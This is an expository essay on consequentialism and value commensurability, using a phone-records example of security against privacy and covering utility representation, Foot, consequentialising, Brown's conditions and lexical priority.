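# Consequentialism and commensurability: the assumptions behind ranking states of the world and choosing actions by the ranking

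## What it means to rank states of the world and act on the ranking

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right, or preferable, depends only on how its outcome ranks against the outcomes of the alternatives. In the theory of value, values are commensurable when a chooser can weigh them against each other and so place the options that realise them in one overall ranking. A very common way of making decisions relies on both ideas. A minister choosing a health policy, for example, lists the available policies, works out what each would lead to, ranks the outcomes, and adopts the policy with the best one.

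If the results of two policies differ in only one respect, such as how many patients recover, there is little to argue about. The comparison is harder when one policy is better for society in one respect and the other is better in another. In *Problems of Incommensurability*, Martijn Boot discusses a worry of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who could see no scale for judging which of two such policies does more for the common good.

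### States, outcomes and values

A state of the world is a description of everything at a given time that matters to the values in question. If security and privacy are all that matter, the description can leave out the weather. An outcome is the state of the world, or the course of events, that follows if someone takes an action. In the simplest case, each action has exactly one outcome and the chooser knows what it is. Real choices usually involve risk, but the basic ideas are easier to see without it.

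A value is something general that makes states better or worse, such as privacy, justice or pleasure. Philosophers call a particular law, or the state of affairs it brings about, a bearer of value, because it realises a value such as privacy to some degree without being that value. People easily confuse values with their bearers, which causes mistakes. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang asks how happiness compares with the pleasure of eating and drinking as a contribution to a good life. There may be no answer in the abstract, but the happiness of achieving a worthwhile life-long goal may well be comparable with the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. So someone who doesn't know how privacy compares with security in general may still be able to rank two particular laws.

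A comparison also has to be made in some respect. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang uses the old contrast between philosophy and pushpin, a children's game. Philosophy may be better for gaining understanding and worse for relaxation or hand-eye coordination, and it makes no sense to ask which is better without specifying a respect. "Better overall" means better with respect to everything that matters in the choice, taken together.

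### An example: security against privacy

Suppose that a government must decide how freely the police may search mobile phone location records, and that only two values matter: public security and personal privacy. An official scores each possible result on both, from 0 to 10.

| State | What the law leads to | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The police search the records freely | 8 | 2 |
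| Q | The police need a judge's warrant | 3 | 7 |
| R | The police need a warrant, but a badly run database loses some records and leaks others | 2 | 6 |
| P+ | As in P, except that phone companies delete records too old to help the police | 8 | 2.5 |

The official first chooses between P, Q and R. P+ is a variation on P that comes in later. So far, a higher score means only more of the value in that column. The official has no unit that covers both columns, just as a doctor has no single unit for a patient's height and temperature.

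Some comparisons are still easy. Q beats R on both security and privacy, so anyone who cares only about these two values should call Q better. Similarly, P+ is better than P because it gains a little privacy and gives up no security. P and Q conflict because P is well ahead on security and Q is well ahead on privacy. P and R also conflict, which is easy to overlook because R looks like the worst option. R is worse than Q, but it still protects privacy far better than P does.

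P's place in the ranking depends on the relative weights of privacy and security, which the table doesn't give. Adding the scores gives P and Q 10 each and R 8, but this treats one point of privacy as worth exactly one point of security, and the official never said that. If privacy counts double, the totals are 12 for P, 17 for Q and 14 for R, so R overtakes P. Q stays ahead of R under any weights that give both values some importance.

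### The relation "at least as good as"

A ranking, in the sense that matters here, is a relation between pairs: X is at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from the corresponding relation between a person's preferences and defines the others from it. Carried over to value, the definitions are these:

- X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but the reverse does not hold.
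- X and Y are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

A preference belongs to a person or group, whereas a claim that one state is better than another may be meant as true regardless of what anyone prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats the two as logically alike, so the same definitions apply to both.

There are two yes-or-no questions to ask about any pair, and so four possible combinations of answers.

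| Is X at least as good as Y? | Is Y at least as good as X? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | X is better |
| No | Yes | Y is better |
| Yes | Yes | X and Y are equally good |
| No | No | Neither is better, and they are not equally good |

The last row causes the trouble. A ranking is complete if that row never occurs, meaning that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Ranking people by height is complete because of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other. A ranking that puts one state above another only when the first scores at least as high on both values, and higher on one, is incomplete because it does not rank P against Q.

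Completeness is nearly trivial if preferences are just patterns of choice, as some economists take them to be. A government that has to pass one of two laws will pass one, and on this reading it thereby shows which it prefers. Choosing doesn't fill gaps in a ranking by value, because passing the law that leads to P does not make P better than Q. Some gaps in people's judgements close when they learn more or think harder. But thinking harder might not tell anyone whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the encyclopedia's discussion of preferences.

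A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. For example, if Anna is at least as tall as Ben and Ben is at least as tall as Carla, Anna is at least as tall as Carla. Transitivity lets the official rank some pairs without comparing them directly. Suppose the official decides that P and Q are equally good. Q is better than R, so P is at least as good as R. R can't also be at least as good as P, because then it would be at least as good as Q, which it is not. So P is better than R. By the same reasoning, if P and Q are equally good, P+ must be better than Q.

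Some philosophers reject transitivity. A buyer might focus on speed when she compares the first of three cars with the second, safety when she compares the second with the third, and beauty when she compares the first with the third, and her three verdicts might then violate transitivity. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that the merit of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. The dispute is unresolved. But a person can accept transitivity and still doubt completeness, and that doubt bears most directly on P and Q.

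### Putting numbers on a ranking

Complete and transitive rankings are attractive partly because numbers can represent them. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same one. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

The proof assigns each option a number by counting how many options in the set, itself included, it is at least as good as. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X's count is no lower than Y's. If X is not at least as good as Y, then by completeness Y is better than X. Y's count then includes every option in X's count plus Y itself, so Y's count is higher. Conversely, for any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so any ranking that numbers can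 represent must be complete.

The count goes wrong for P, Q and R if we use only the comparisons that hold on both values. Q is at least as good as itself and R, so it gets 2. P and R each get 1, because each is at least as good only as itself. Read as utilities, these numbers make P equal to R and worse than Q, but the scores on the two values support neither claim. No other formula would help, because any numbers would either rank one of P and Q above the other or make them tie.

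The numbers in an ordinal ranking show only order. A traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam could label the three cities 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. A cardinal ranking also shows how large the gaps are, for example whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps with lotteries. The traveller compares a certain trip to Bangkok with a ticket that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she likes the two options equally. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. Both scales mean the same thing because the zero point and the size of the unit can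 be chosen freely.

An ordinal ranking is enough to choose the best of several certain outcomes, but risky choices, such as those between lotteries, require cardinal numbers.

### From values to a ranking, and from the ranking to an action

The minister's way of deciding has two steps, and each rests on its own assumption.

The first step is to turn values into a ranking of states. The official begins with two rankings, one by security (P, then Q, then R) and one by privacy (Q, then R, then P), and has to combine them into a single overall ranking. This requires commensurability, meaning some way of weighing security against privacy that places P above, below or level with Q.

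The second step uses the ranking of states to choose an action. Passing the free-search law leads to P, passing the warrant law leads to Q, and passing the warrant law without money for a decent database leads to R. If P ranks first overall, the government should pass the free-search law. This step assumes consequentialism, because the choice depends only on the states the three actions lead to.

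Critics can reject either step while accepting the other. One critic rejects the second step. She agrees that P is the best state but opposes the free-search law because the police wrong innocent people by searching their records without suspicion, however well things turn out. A consequentialist may answer that this wrong belongs in the description of the outcome, though how far that answer can go is much debated. Another critic accepts that only outcomes matter but denies that P is better than Q, worse than Q or exactly as good. On his view, the first step ranks Q above R but leaves P unranked. The second step then selects no state, because none is at least as good as all the others.

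Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, state the second critic's point more generally: if two acts lead to outcomes that cannot be ranked in the ordinary way, conventional consequentialism gives no guidance about which to do. They add that rival theories face a similar problem. The view that people ought to do what they have most reason to do also gives no guidance when the reasons for one act are neither stronger than, weaker than, nor as strong as the reasons for the other.

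People who choose actions by ranking states of the world seldom state the assumptions behind the method, but Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) name both consequentialism and commensurability in *Value alignment*. Their paper formally models how well the rules that govern software agents fit human values.

### What "incommensurable" means

The word "commensurability" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side cannot be expressed in whole numbers, so the two lengths seemed to lack a common measure. Philosophers later applied the word to values but did not agree on its meaning. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes the result as "a jumble of loosely related ideas."

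Two options are incommensurable, as the word is used from here on, when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good (the last row of the table of answers above). Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh use the word the same way in their 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Chang uses it for the weaker claim that options share no unit of value, and a reader who moves between authors can easily confuse the two. Options without a shared unit can still be ranked. As Chang points out, one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. The method needs an order of states before it needs any unit, which is a good reason to keep the word for options that cannot be ranked.

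Other authors define these terms differently. Boot applies "incommensurable" to values that have no common scale and calls options "incompletely comparable" when no ranking of them holds. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry used "incommensurable" for abstract values and "incomparable" for the concrete things that bear them. Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" for every case in which the ordinary comparisons fail to hold determinately, including cases where they fail because "better" is vague. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s set off much of the modern debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. The two terms are worth distinguishing, because two options are incomparable if no positive value relation of any kind holds between them, and Chang thinks that options can be incommensurable in the sense adopted here and still be comparable.

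These definitions don't show that P and Q, or any other pair, are incommensurable. The official may not have found the right weights yet. The first question is therefore whether the two assumptions are true, that is, whether outcomes settle which action is preferable and whether values such as security and privacy always combine into one complete ranking. The second is what a chooser loses if either assumption is false. Q is better than R with or without an exchange rate between security and privacy, so the method can still rank some pairs without commensurability. It is much harder to say whether that is enough to help a government that must choose between P and Q.

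## Consequentialism: how a ranking of outcomes becomes a verdict on actions

A consequentialist about actions holds that the ranking of outcomes alone makes an action right or wrong. A minister choosing between the free-search law and the warrant law may cite an election promise or the rights of phone owners, but must then show that these change how the two outcomes rank. Consequentialists can also judge other things by their results. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, mentions sets of rules and sets of motives on its page *varieties of consequentialism*, and McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, adds character traits. Choosing actions by the states they lead to requires consequentialism about actions.

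This definition leaves open which outcomes are good. Someone might think that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. This theory is absurd, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* still classifies it as consequentialist, because under the theory whether an act is right depends only on its consequences.

Utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, is much more specific than consequentialism. The encyclopedia breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of which a person can accept or reject separately. One is consequentialism itself. Others are that only pleasure and pain matter, that the best outcome has the largest total of pleasure minus pain, and that everyone's benefits count equally. G. E. Moore was a consequentialist who rejected the claim about pleasure and counted beauty and knowledge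 as good in themselves.

Consequentialism is also different from self-interest. An ethical egoist ranks outcomes by how good they are for the person acting, while a utilitarian ranks them by how good they are for everyone, so utilitarianism can require that person to give up her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* treats egoism as one version of consequentialism, but some philosophers would exclude it because they reserve the word "consequentialism" for theories that give every agent the same ranking.

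Consequentialists disagree about how high an action's outcome has to rank for the action to be right. Maximisers hold that an action is right only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Satisficers count any action as right if its outcome is good enough, even when a better one is available. Scalar consequentialists draw no line between right and wrong, and call actions only better or worse.

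Consequentialists don't have to believe that people should calculate before they act. Most offer a standard of rightness and leave open how people should decide what to do, much as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight although golfers don't work them out before a shot. Under such a standard, whether an action is right may depend on its actual results or its foreseeable ones. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. She acted wrongly if rightness depends on actual results, though nobody should blame her, but she did nothing wrong if it depends on foreseeable results.

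### The argument from the better outcome

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot rejected consequentialism, but she also gave a famous account of its appeal. What haunts us, she wrote in her 1985 paper "Utilitarianism and the Virtues", is the idea that nobody could ever be right "to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better." Her thought is about what people prefer, and consequentialism is about what they do, so the argument needs a premise to connect the two. Using the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can set it out like this:

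1. Some of the outcomes that an agent can bring about are better than others.
2. It is never right to prefer a worse outcome to a better one.
3. An agent may always bring about the outcome that she ought to prefer to every alternative.
4. So it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome.

Premise 3 draws support from the common view that people act to make the world go one way rather than another. If that's right, it would be odd to tell someone which outcome she ought to want and then forbid her to bring it about. But the conclusion is weaker than maximising consequentialism, because it permits the best action without forbidding the second best. A maximiser has to add that doing less good than one could is wrong.

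A case called Transplant tests the conclusion. Five hospital patients will die unless they get new organs, and each needs a different one. A sixth man has come in for routine tests, and his tissue matches theirs. A surgeon could kill him and save the five, certain that nobody would ever find out. If the two outcomes differ only in the number of deaths, the surgeon brings about the better one by killing him. By the argument above, that can't be wrong, and a maximiser must add that it would be wrong to let the man go home, which most people find abominable.

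Some utilitarians accept the result. They say our moral intuitions evolved for normal situations, so we shouldn't trust them about a hospital where secrets never leak. Their position is consistent, but it means giving up a judgement that many people hold more firmly than any of the premises.

Most utilitarians would rather change the ranking. If one killing is worse than five deaths from disease, the world without the operation ranks higher, and the surgeon should leave the man alone. But suppose the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them. Then there will be five killings if the surgeon refuses and only one if he operates, so even the new ranking favours the operation. Most people still think he must not do it. They seem to think the surgeon has a duty not to kill, rather than a duty to minimise the number of killings.

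Promises raise the same difficulty. W. D. Ross pointed out that if breaking a promise would create slightly more happiness than keeping it, a classic utilitarian must say that one ought to break it. A consequentialist can avoid this by treating a broken promise as bad in itself, so that a small gain in happiness no longer makes up for it. But she must still say that one ought to break a promise when doing so would stop other people from breaking two.

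### End states and whole histories

Breaking a promise can lower the rank of an outcome only if the outcome includes the act of breaking it. Classic utilitarians usually count only what an action causes, because all the pleasure and pain it produces comes afterwards. Consequentialists now commonly take the outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the action, including the action itself. Campbell Brown takes the broadest view in *Consequentialize This* (2011), where the outcome of an action is the entire possible world that would exist if someone performed it, including its past and future.

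Suppose that the warrant law is in force two years from now and works well. In one history, the government first consulted the courts, as it had promised. In the other, it broke that promise, but nobody noticed and no trace of it remains. The two histories must tie if we rank end states only by what is happening at that point, but if we rank whole histories, we can put the one in which the government kept its promise higher. Any ranking of end states gives us a ranking of histories, since we can rank each history by its last state, but many rankings of histories can't be derived from any ranking of end states.

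Punishment is another example. Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A consequentialist who agrees can hold that a world with a crime and its punishment is better than one where the same crime goes unpunished, even though punishment adds pain. To judge how the prisoner's pain affects the value of the world, she needs to know what he did earlier.

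We can write the past into an end state, as in "a state in which the government once broke its promise", but we are then ranking histories, because two states that are alike in every present respect can rank differently. The important question is whether facts about the past may count after their effects have gone.

Ranking histories, as some formal models of AI agents do, means comparing far more items than ranking end states. Suppose a government makes ten yes-or-no decisions, and the end state depends only on how many times it says yes. There are 11 possible end states but 1,024 possible histories. With so many more items to rank, a consequentialist also has far more room to adjust the ranking until it matches what she already believed about right and wrong.

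### Foot's objection to "a better state of affairs"

So far the consequentialist has met each counterexample by revising her view of which outcomes are better. Foot doubted that calling one outcome better than another has the meaning the argument needs. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she said that she couldn't get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like "the best state of affairs", whereas virtues and vices made sense to her.

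Foot thought the phrase was sometimes meaningful. In everyday use, a good state of affairs is the kind of thing a benevolent person should want. But benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may do. On her view, we understand "the best outcome" only as the outcome a benevolent person would favour among those achievable by actions that justice permits.

Two of Foot's cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), show how this works. In Rescue I, you are driving a jeep along a shore to save one person from the tide when you learn that you could save five others instead. In Rescue II, you can reach the five only by running over and killing someone. Foot thought you may save the five in the first case but not in the second. In the first, justice permits either rescue, so a benevolent driver can compare them and call saving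 five better. In the second, justice has already ruled out the killing, so it isn't among the actions she compares. A driver who refuses to kill has therefore not knowingly chosen a worse state of affairs over a better one. She also need not lack benevolence, since Foot held that a man whose charity is limited only by his justice "is not less than perfect in charity."

A consequentialist ranks the outcomes first and then uses the ranking to determine which actions are permissible. If Foot is right, premise 1 assumes too much, because the ranking has no meaning until we know which actions are just.

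A consequentialist can reply with cases in which nobody acts. An earthquake that kills five people is worse than one that kills one, and we can see this without settling any question of justice. Foot can agree, because benevolence is the only virtue relevant there. But the lives are just as valuable when someone could save them by killing, so she has to explain why a comparison that made sense for the earthquake stops making sense for the jeep. Her theory offers an explanation, but only someone who already gives justice this role is likely to accept it.

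The philosopher James Dreier gives a different reply. He finds it quite plausible that a parent should prefer her own children's safety to that of someone else's. Yet it might be better, from an impartial point of view, if the other family's child survived. So "better" seems to have a sense after all, namely what an impartial person should prefer. This preserves premise 1 but gives up premise 2, because the parent is right to prefer an outcome that is worse in this sense.

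The philosopher Douglas Portmore drops the word "better" and ranks outcomes by how much reason the agent has to prefer them. A critic can no longer complain that "a better state of affairs" is obscure, and premise 3 applies directly. But different parents have reasons to prefer different outcomes, so Portmore gives up the single ranking that everyone shares. Foot's objection doesn't refute every form of consequentialism, but it challenges the form that sounded most obvious, in which everyone can see which outcome is best before any moral question comes up.

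### Consequentialising

If a ranking of outcomes may take account of broken promises and may differ between agents, perhaps any moral theory could be restated as one. Philosophers call this kind of restatement consequentialising. In 1993, Dreier described the basic strategy, which is to find the features of actions that a theory treats as morally relevant and count them among the consequences. The most mechanical version uses the theory's verdicts to rank the outcome of every permitted action above the outcomes of its forbidden alternatives. The rule "Bring about an outcome that no alternative outranks" then gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

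The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the rule that Abe must not break his promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. In one outcome Abe breaks his promise, and in the other Bert and Carl break theirs. For illustration, I give Abe's own promise an extra weight of three.

| | Abe keeps his promise | Abe breaks his promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that Abe breaks | 0 | 1 |
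| Promises that Bert and Carl break | 2 | 0 |
| Badness if all broken promises count equally | 2 | 1 |
| Badness for Abe if his own count three times | 2 | 3 |

If we only count broken promises, Abe should break his. To explain why he should keep it, we have to rank outcomes from his position and give his own promises more weight. Suppose his own broken promise counts *w* times as much as anyone else's. Keeping it then has a badness of 2, for the two promises other people break, and breaking it has a badness of *w*, so he should keep it whenever *w* is greater than 2. A bystander gives all three promises the same weight and so ranks the outcome where Abe breaks his promise as better. Neither ranking is mistaken, because each is relative to a person.

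A weight of three would fail if Abe could prevent four other people from breaking their promises. More generally, he needs a weight greater than the number of promises he could save, so no finite weight gives an absolute rule. An absolute rule requires lexical priority for his own promises, which means that he ranks outcomes by those first and considers other people's only to break ties. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives a similar example about lying and treats an absolute ban as, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

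Even this isn't enough if Abe will break two promises next week unless he breaks one today. All three promises are his own, so his ranking puts breaking one today above breaking two next week. Someone who thinks he must still keep today's promise has to make the ranking relative to times as well as people, and give extra weight to what Abe does now.

Critics call such rankings a gimmick. Whether that matters depends on what the rankings are for, and neither Dreier nor Seth Lazar needs them to explain why anything is wrong. Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and he concludes that the line between consequentialists and their opponents is unimportant. Lazar restates moral rules as rankings so that he can apply decision theory to them when people don't know what their actions will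 lead to.

Portmore argues that Abe should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. He is also willing to give up some ordinary moral verdicts if the rankings needed to support them are implausible. Ross would have said that Portmore has the order of explanation backwards, since breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. Matching ordinary verdicts can't settle this disagreement, because other theories can match them too. A Kantian could assume that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, and would then agree with the utilitarian about every action, but nobody would take this agreement as evidence for Kant.

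The mechanical version also has a practical problem. A government that doesn't know which law it should pass can't find out from a ranking built from the answer. Such a ranking is useful only if it extends to cases where the verdict is still unknown, as Lazar hopes his will.

### Brown's three conditions

Brown argues that some moral theories are not consequentialist under any ranking, even on a definition that he has tried to make generous. If every theory were consequentialist under some ranking, we would learn nothing about a theory by calling it consequentialist. Brown models each choice as a person facing a finite set of possible worlds, and a moral theory specifies which of them that person may rightly bring about. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds on which the right options in every choice are those at least as good as every alternative.

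Brown proves that a theory passes this test exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** if two people face the same set of options, the same options are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance:** if X is right and Y is wrong in one choice, Y is wrong in every choice that includes X.

Any theory that maximises a single complete ranking meets all three conditions. Surprisingly, the conditions are also enough to construct the ranking from the verdicts. Y counts as at least as good as X if Y is right when those two are the only options. The ranking is complete because at least one of the two is always right.

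The ranking is also transitive. Suppose that Z is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as X, but Z is not at least as good as X. Then X is right and Z is wrong in a choice between those two, so by dominance Z is wrong when all three are available. Y must also be wrong among the three. If it were right, dominance would make Z wrong in a choice between Y and Z, but Z is at least as good as Y. The same reasoning, applied to X and Y, makes X wrong. All three options are then wrong, which the second condition forbids. Agent neutrality makes the resulting ranking the same for everyone.

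The first condition excludes the rule about Abe. Two worlds might differ in who violates a right, with me violating it in the first and you in the second. If each of us must avoid violating rights ourselves, I have to choose the second world and you have to choose the first. Theories with special duties to one's own family fail the condition for the same reason.

The second condition excludes theories with absolute prohibitions that can conflict. If breaking a promise is always wrong, a person who has made two incompatible promises will act wrongly whatever they do. Martin Peterson has suggested reproducing this dilemma with a circular ranking, in which A is above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is worse than some other option. This requires giving up transitivity.

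Satisficing fails the dominance condition. Suppose an action is right if its outcome contains at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best available outcome. If the available outcomes are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so choosing 100 is right and choosing 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the cut-off drops to 80, and choosing 80 becomes right even though 100 is still available. No single ranking that we maximise can produce both verdicts. Many philosophers still call satisficers consequentialists, which is reasonable because satisficers rank outcomes and judge actions by the ranking. Brown's usage is narrower because it defines "the good" as whatever people ought to maximise.

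Portmore and others would resist the first exclusion by letting the ranking depend on the agent. Brown considers a ranking of pairs, each a world and a person, so that "this world for Abe" can rank differently from "this world for Bert". But Abe only chooses between worlds for Abe, so we can't learn from his choices how a world for Abe compares with a world for Bert. Many different rankings of pairs therefore fit the same verdicts. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories give each person a different thing to maximise, rather than a single thing that everyone ought to maximise.

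That conclusion seems right, but an agent-relative consequentialist can accept it, because people can act without making the comparisons that Brown's argument leaves open. If the other two conditions hold, each person still has exactly one ranking of worlds.

### What the ranking has to be like

Consequentialists can use a ranking to judge actions only if it covers the outcomes of the available actions, in enough detail to include everything that matters. It can't put A above B, B above C and C above A, and the order of two outcomes can't change because a third becomes available. Brown also assumes that the ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of outcomes, although whether consequentialists need this is a separate question. Finally, if the ranking is meant to explain why actions are right, we need a way to arrive at it without relying on verdicts about which actions are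 right.

If the ranking can differ from agent to agent, each person's choices must still fit one stable order, so the theory still excludes moral dilemmas and satisficing. But people no longer share an aim. In the promise case, a bystander who could trick Abe into breaking his word would have reason to do so under her ranking, and Abe would have reason to stop her under his, even though both would be applying the same theory correctly.

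The original argument also becomes less appealing. "It can't be wrong to make the world better" sounds close to obvious, whereas "it can't be wrong to bring about what ranks highest for you" needs a defence of the particular ranking. If everybody shared one ranking, the official with the phone records could rank the laws' outcomes for whoever had to decide. But if each agent has a separate ranking, she would first have to ask who was deciding, because a minister who had promised voters to protect their records might have to rank the outcomes differently from a successor who had promised nothing.

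## Commensurability: ordering, measuring and adding values

Before a consequentialist can judge actions by an overall ranking of outcomes, she needs to have one. The official with the phone records can combine her rankings by security and by privacy only if the two values are commensurable, but people use that word for at least four different claims:

- **Monism:** there is only one fundamental value, and everything else is good as a form of it or a means to it.
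- **A common scale:** one unit measures the value of every state, whichever values the state realises.
- **A complete ranking:** of any two states, one is at least as good as the other overall.
- **Fixed weights:** the overall value of a state is the sum of its scores on the separate values, after multiplying each score by a weight that never changes.

Commensurability, as used here, requires only a complete ranking. Fixed weights would provide a common scale, the weighted total. A common scale would provide a complete ranking, because any two numbers can be ordered.

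Neither step holds in reverse. Options can have an order without sharing a unit, and a common scale doesn't guarantee fixed weights. Moore, for example, thought that goodness comes in amounts, but that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Monism doesn't imply any of the other claims, though people often cite it as a reason to believe them.

### One value or many

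Most people talk as if there were many values, such as happiness, liberty and friendship. Pluralists think there are, while monists think that all of them reduce to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) classes Moore as a monist because he thought that all good things share a single property of goodness, although he accepted that many kinds of thing have it. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is any such property, arguing that a good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways. Monism was the dominant view for most of the history of philosophy, but Blum counts only a few contemporary defenders.

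It can be hard to tell whether a theory is monist. Someone who says that only well-being matters may be using "well-being" as a name for a list that includes pleasure, health and achievement. Similarly, a critic can say that a pluralist with a common scale has only one real value, which is whatever the scale measures. But if security and privacy have in common only that they make states better, calling their combined contribution "overall goodness" doesn't reduce either to the other.

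Donald Regan, one of the remaining monists, argues that of any two well-specified things, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. Monism alone doesn't imply this. Chang uses Michael Stocker's example of the sharp rush of pleasure at welcome news and the long, languorous pleasure of an afternoon on the beach. A hedonist who cares about both intensity and duration has to weigh one against the other, much as the official has to weigh security against privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a monist must also assume that the single value gives a complete measure for comparing any two things.

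Pluralism doesn't rule out a complete ranking either. Suppose the official thinks security and privacy are separate values, and ranks states by multiplying the two scores. P gets 16, Q gets 21 and R gets 12, so Q comes first, then P, then R. The ranking is complete because every state gets a number, but she has not said that privacy is a kind of security or that both are kinds of something else. She can also regret the security that Q gives up. Pluralists such as Stocker and Bernard Williams think such regret makes little sense if the chosen option just contains more of the same thing.

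Henry Richardson distinguished strong from weak commensurability of values. Under strong commensurability, one common value ranks the options in every conflict. Under weak commensurability, some value ranks the options in each conflict, but it can be a different value each time. David Wiggins defined incommensurable values as those for which there is "no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations where they conflict. That definition rules out strong commensurability but not weak commensurability.

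However, weak commensurability is not enough for a ranking. The car buyer who switched between speed, safety and beauty had a preference between any two cars, but she could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An official who settles each conflict by whatever value seems appropriate may also have cyclic preferences.

Richardson also rejected the common assumption that rational choice needs a single measure. In *Is commensurability a prerequisite of rational choice?* (1994), he considers someone who must choose between staying at an enlightening philosophy lecture and joining the family for dinner. He argues that people can bring order to their aims without one standard that measures them all. If so, the official can look for a ranking without first deciding what single quantity measures both security and privacy.

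### Values that outrank others in any amount

Some philosophers call two values incommensurable when one always outranks the other. James Griffin said that value A trumps value B if any amount of A, however small, is more valuable than any amount of B, however large. In a weaker relation, which he called discontinuity, enough of A is more valuable than any amount of B, although a smaller amount of A might not be.

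Chang illustrates both relations by comparing the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. If limbs trump chocolate, no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of a little finger. If the relation is only discontinuity, a vast amount of chocolate might outrank the use of a little finger, but no amount could outrank the use of a big toe. The same distinction separates extreme from moderate views about duty. On an extreme view, no benefit could justify a lie, while a moderate might allow a lie that prevents a nuclear holocaust.

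These relations don't leave gaps in a ranking. If security trumps privacy, the official knows that P is better than Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that discontinuity is even compatible with a common scale. Suppose that the first chocolate bar is worth half a unit and each further bar is worth half as much as the one before. Then *n* bars are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ units, which is always less than 1. If the use of a big toe is worth 2 units, no number of bars can outrank it, but we can still calculate how much better it is than ten bars.

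According to a well-known argument against common scales, if one unit measured the value of your child and the value of a beach holiday, your attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree. Kant drew a related distinction between things that have a dignity and things that have a price. But a common scale could put the child above any number of holidays. It would also measure only how good things are, and there might be other reasons why grief is the right response to one loss and mild disappointment to the other. The argument is stronger against the view that enough holidays could make up for the loss of a child, and it doesn't count against a complete ranking.

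Trumping corresponds to lexical priority, the rule Abe needed for his own promises. If the official's security scores are whole numbers and privacy runs from 0 to 10, she can apply this rule with fixed weights, counting security 11 times and privacy once. One step of security then outweighs the whole range of privacy. P gets 90, Q gets 40 and R gets 28. If security could change by a tenth of a point, the weight would have to be more than 100. Finer steps require larger weights, so if security can vary continuously, no weight is large enough.

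### Rankings that no numbers can represent

Another formula might work where weights fail. As we saw, a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many states always has a utility function. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that the same is true for infinitely many states if we can list them as a first, a second, a third and so on. We go down the list and give each state a number. A state that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. Any other state gets a number above all the earlier ones, below them all, or between two of them, depending on its place in the ranking. There is always room because there is a fraction between any two numbers.

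The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that this fails for lexical priority over two continuous quantities. Suppose that security and privacy can each take any value from 0 to 10, that security has lexical priority, and that some function *u* represents the ranking. Then:

1. At any security level *s*, more privacy is better, so *u*(*s*, 10) is greater than *u*(*s*, 0). Some fraction lies between these two numbers.
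2. At any higher security level *t*, even the state with no privacy is better than every state at level *s*, so *u*(*t*, 0) is greater than *u*(*s*, 10).
3. The intervals for different security levels therefore never overlap, and each contains a fraction that the others don't.
4. So there are at least as many fractions as there are security levels.

Step 4 is false. We can put all the fractions in a list, but Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers from 0 to 10. So there is no such function, however complicated the formula.

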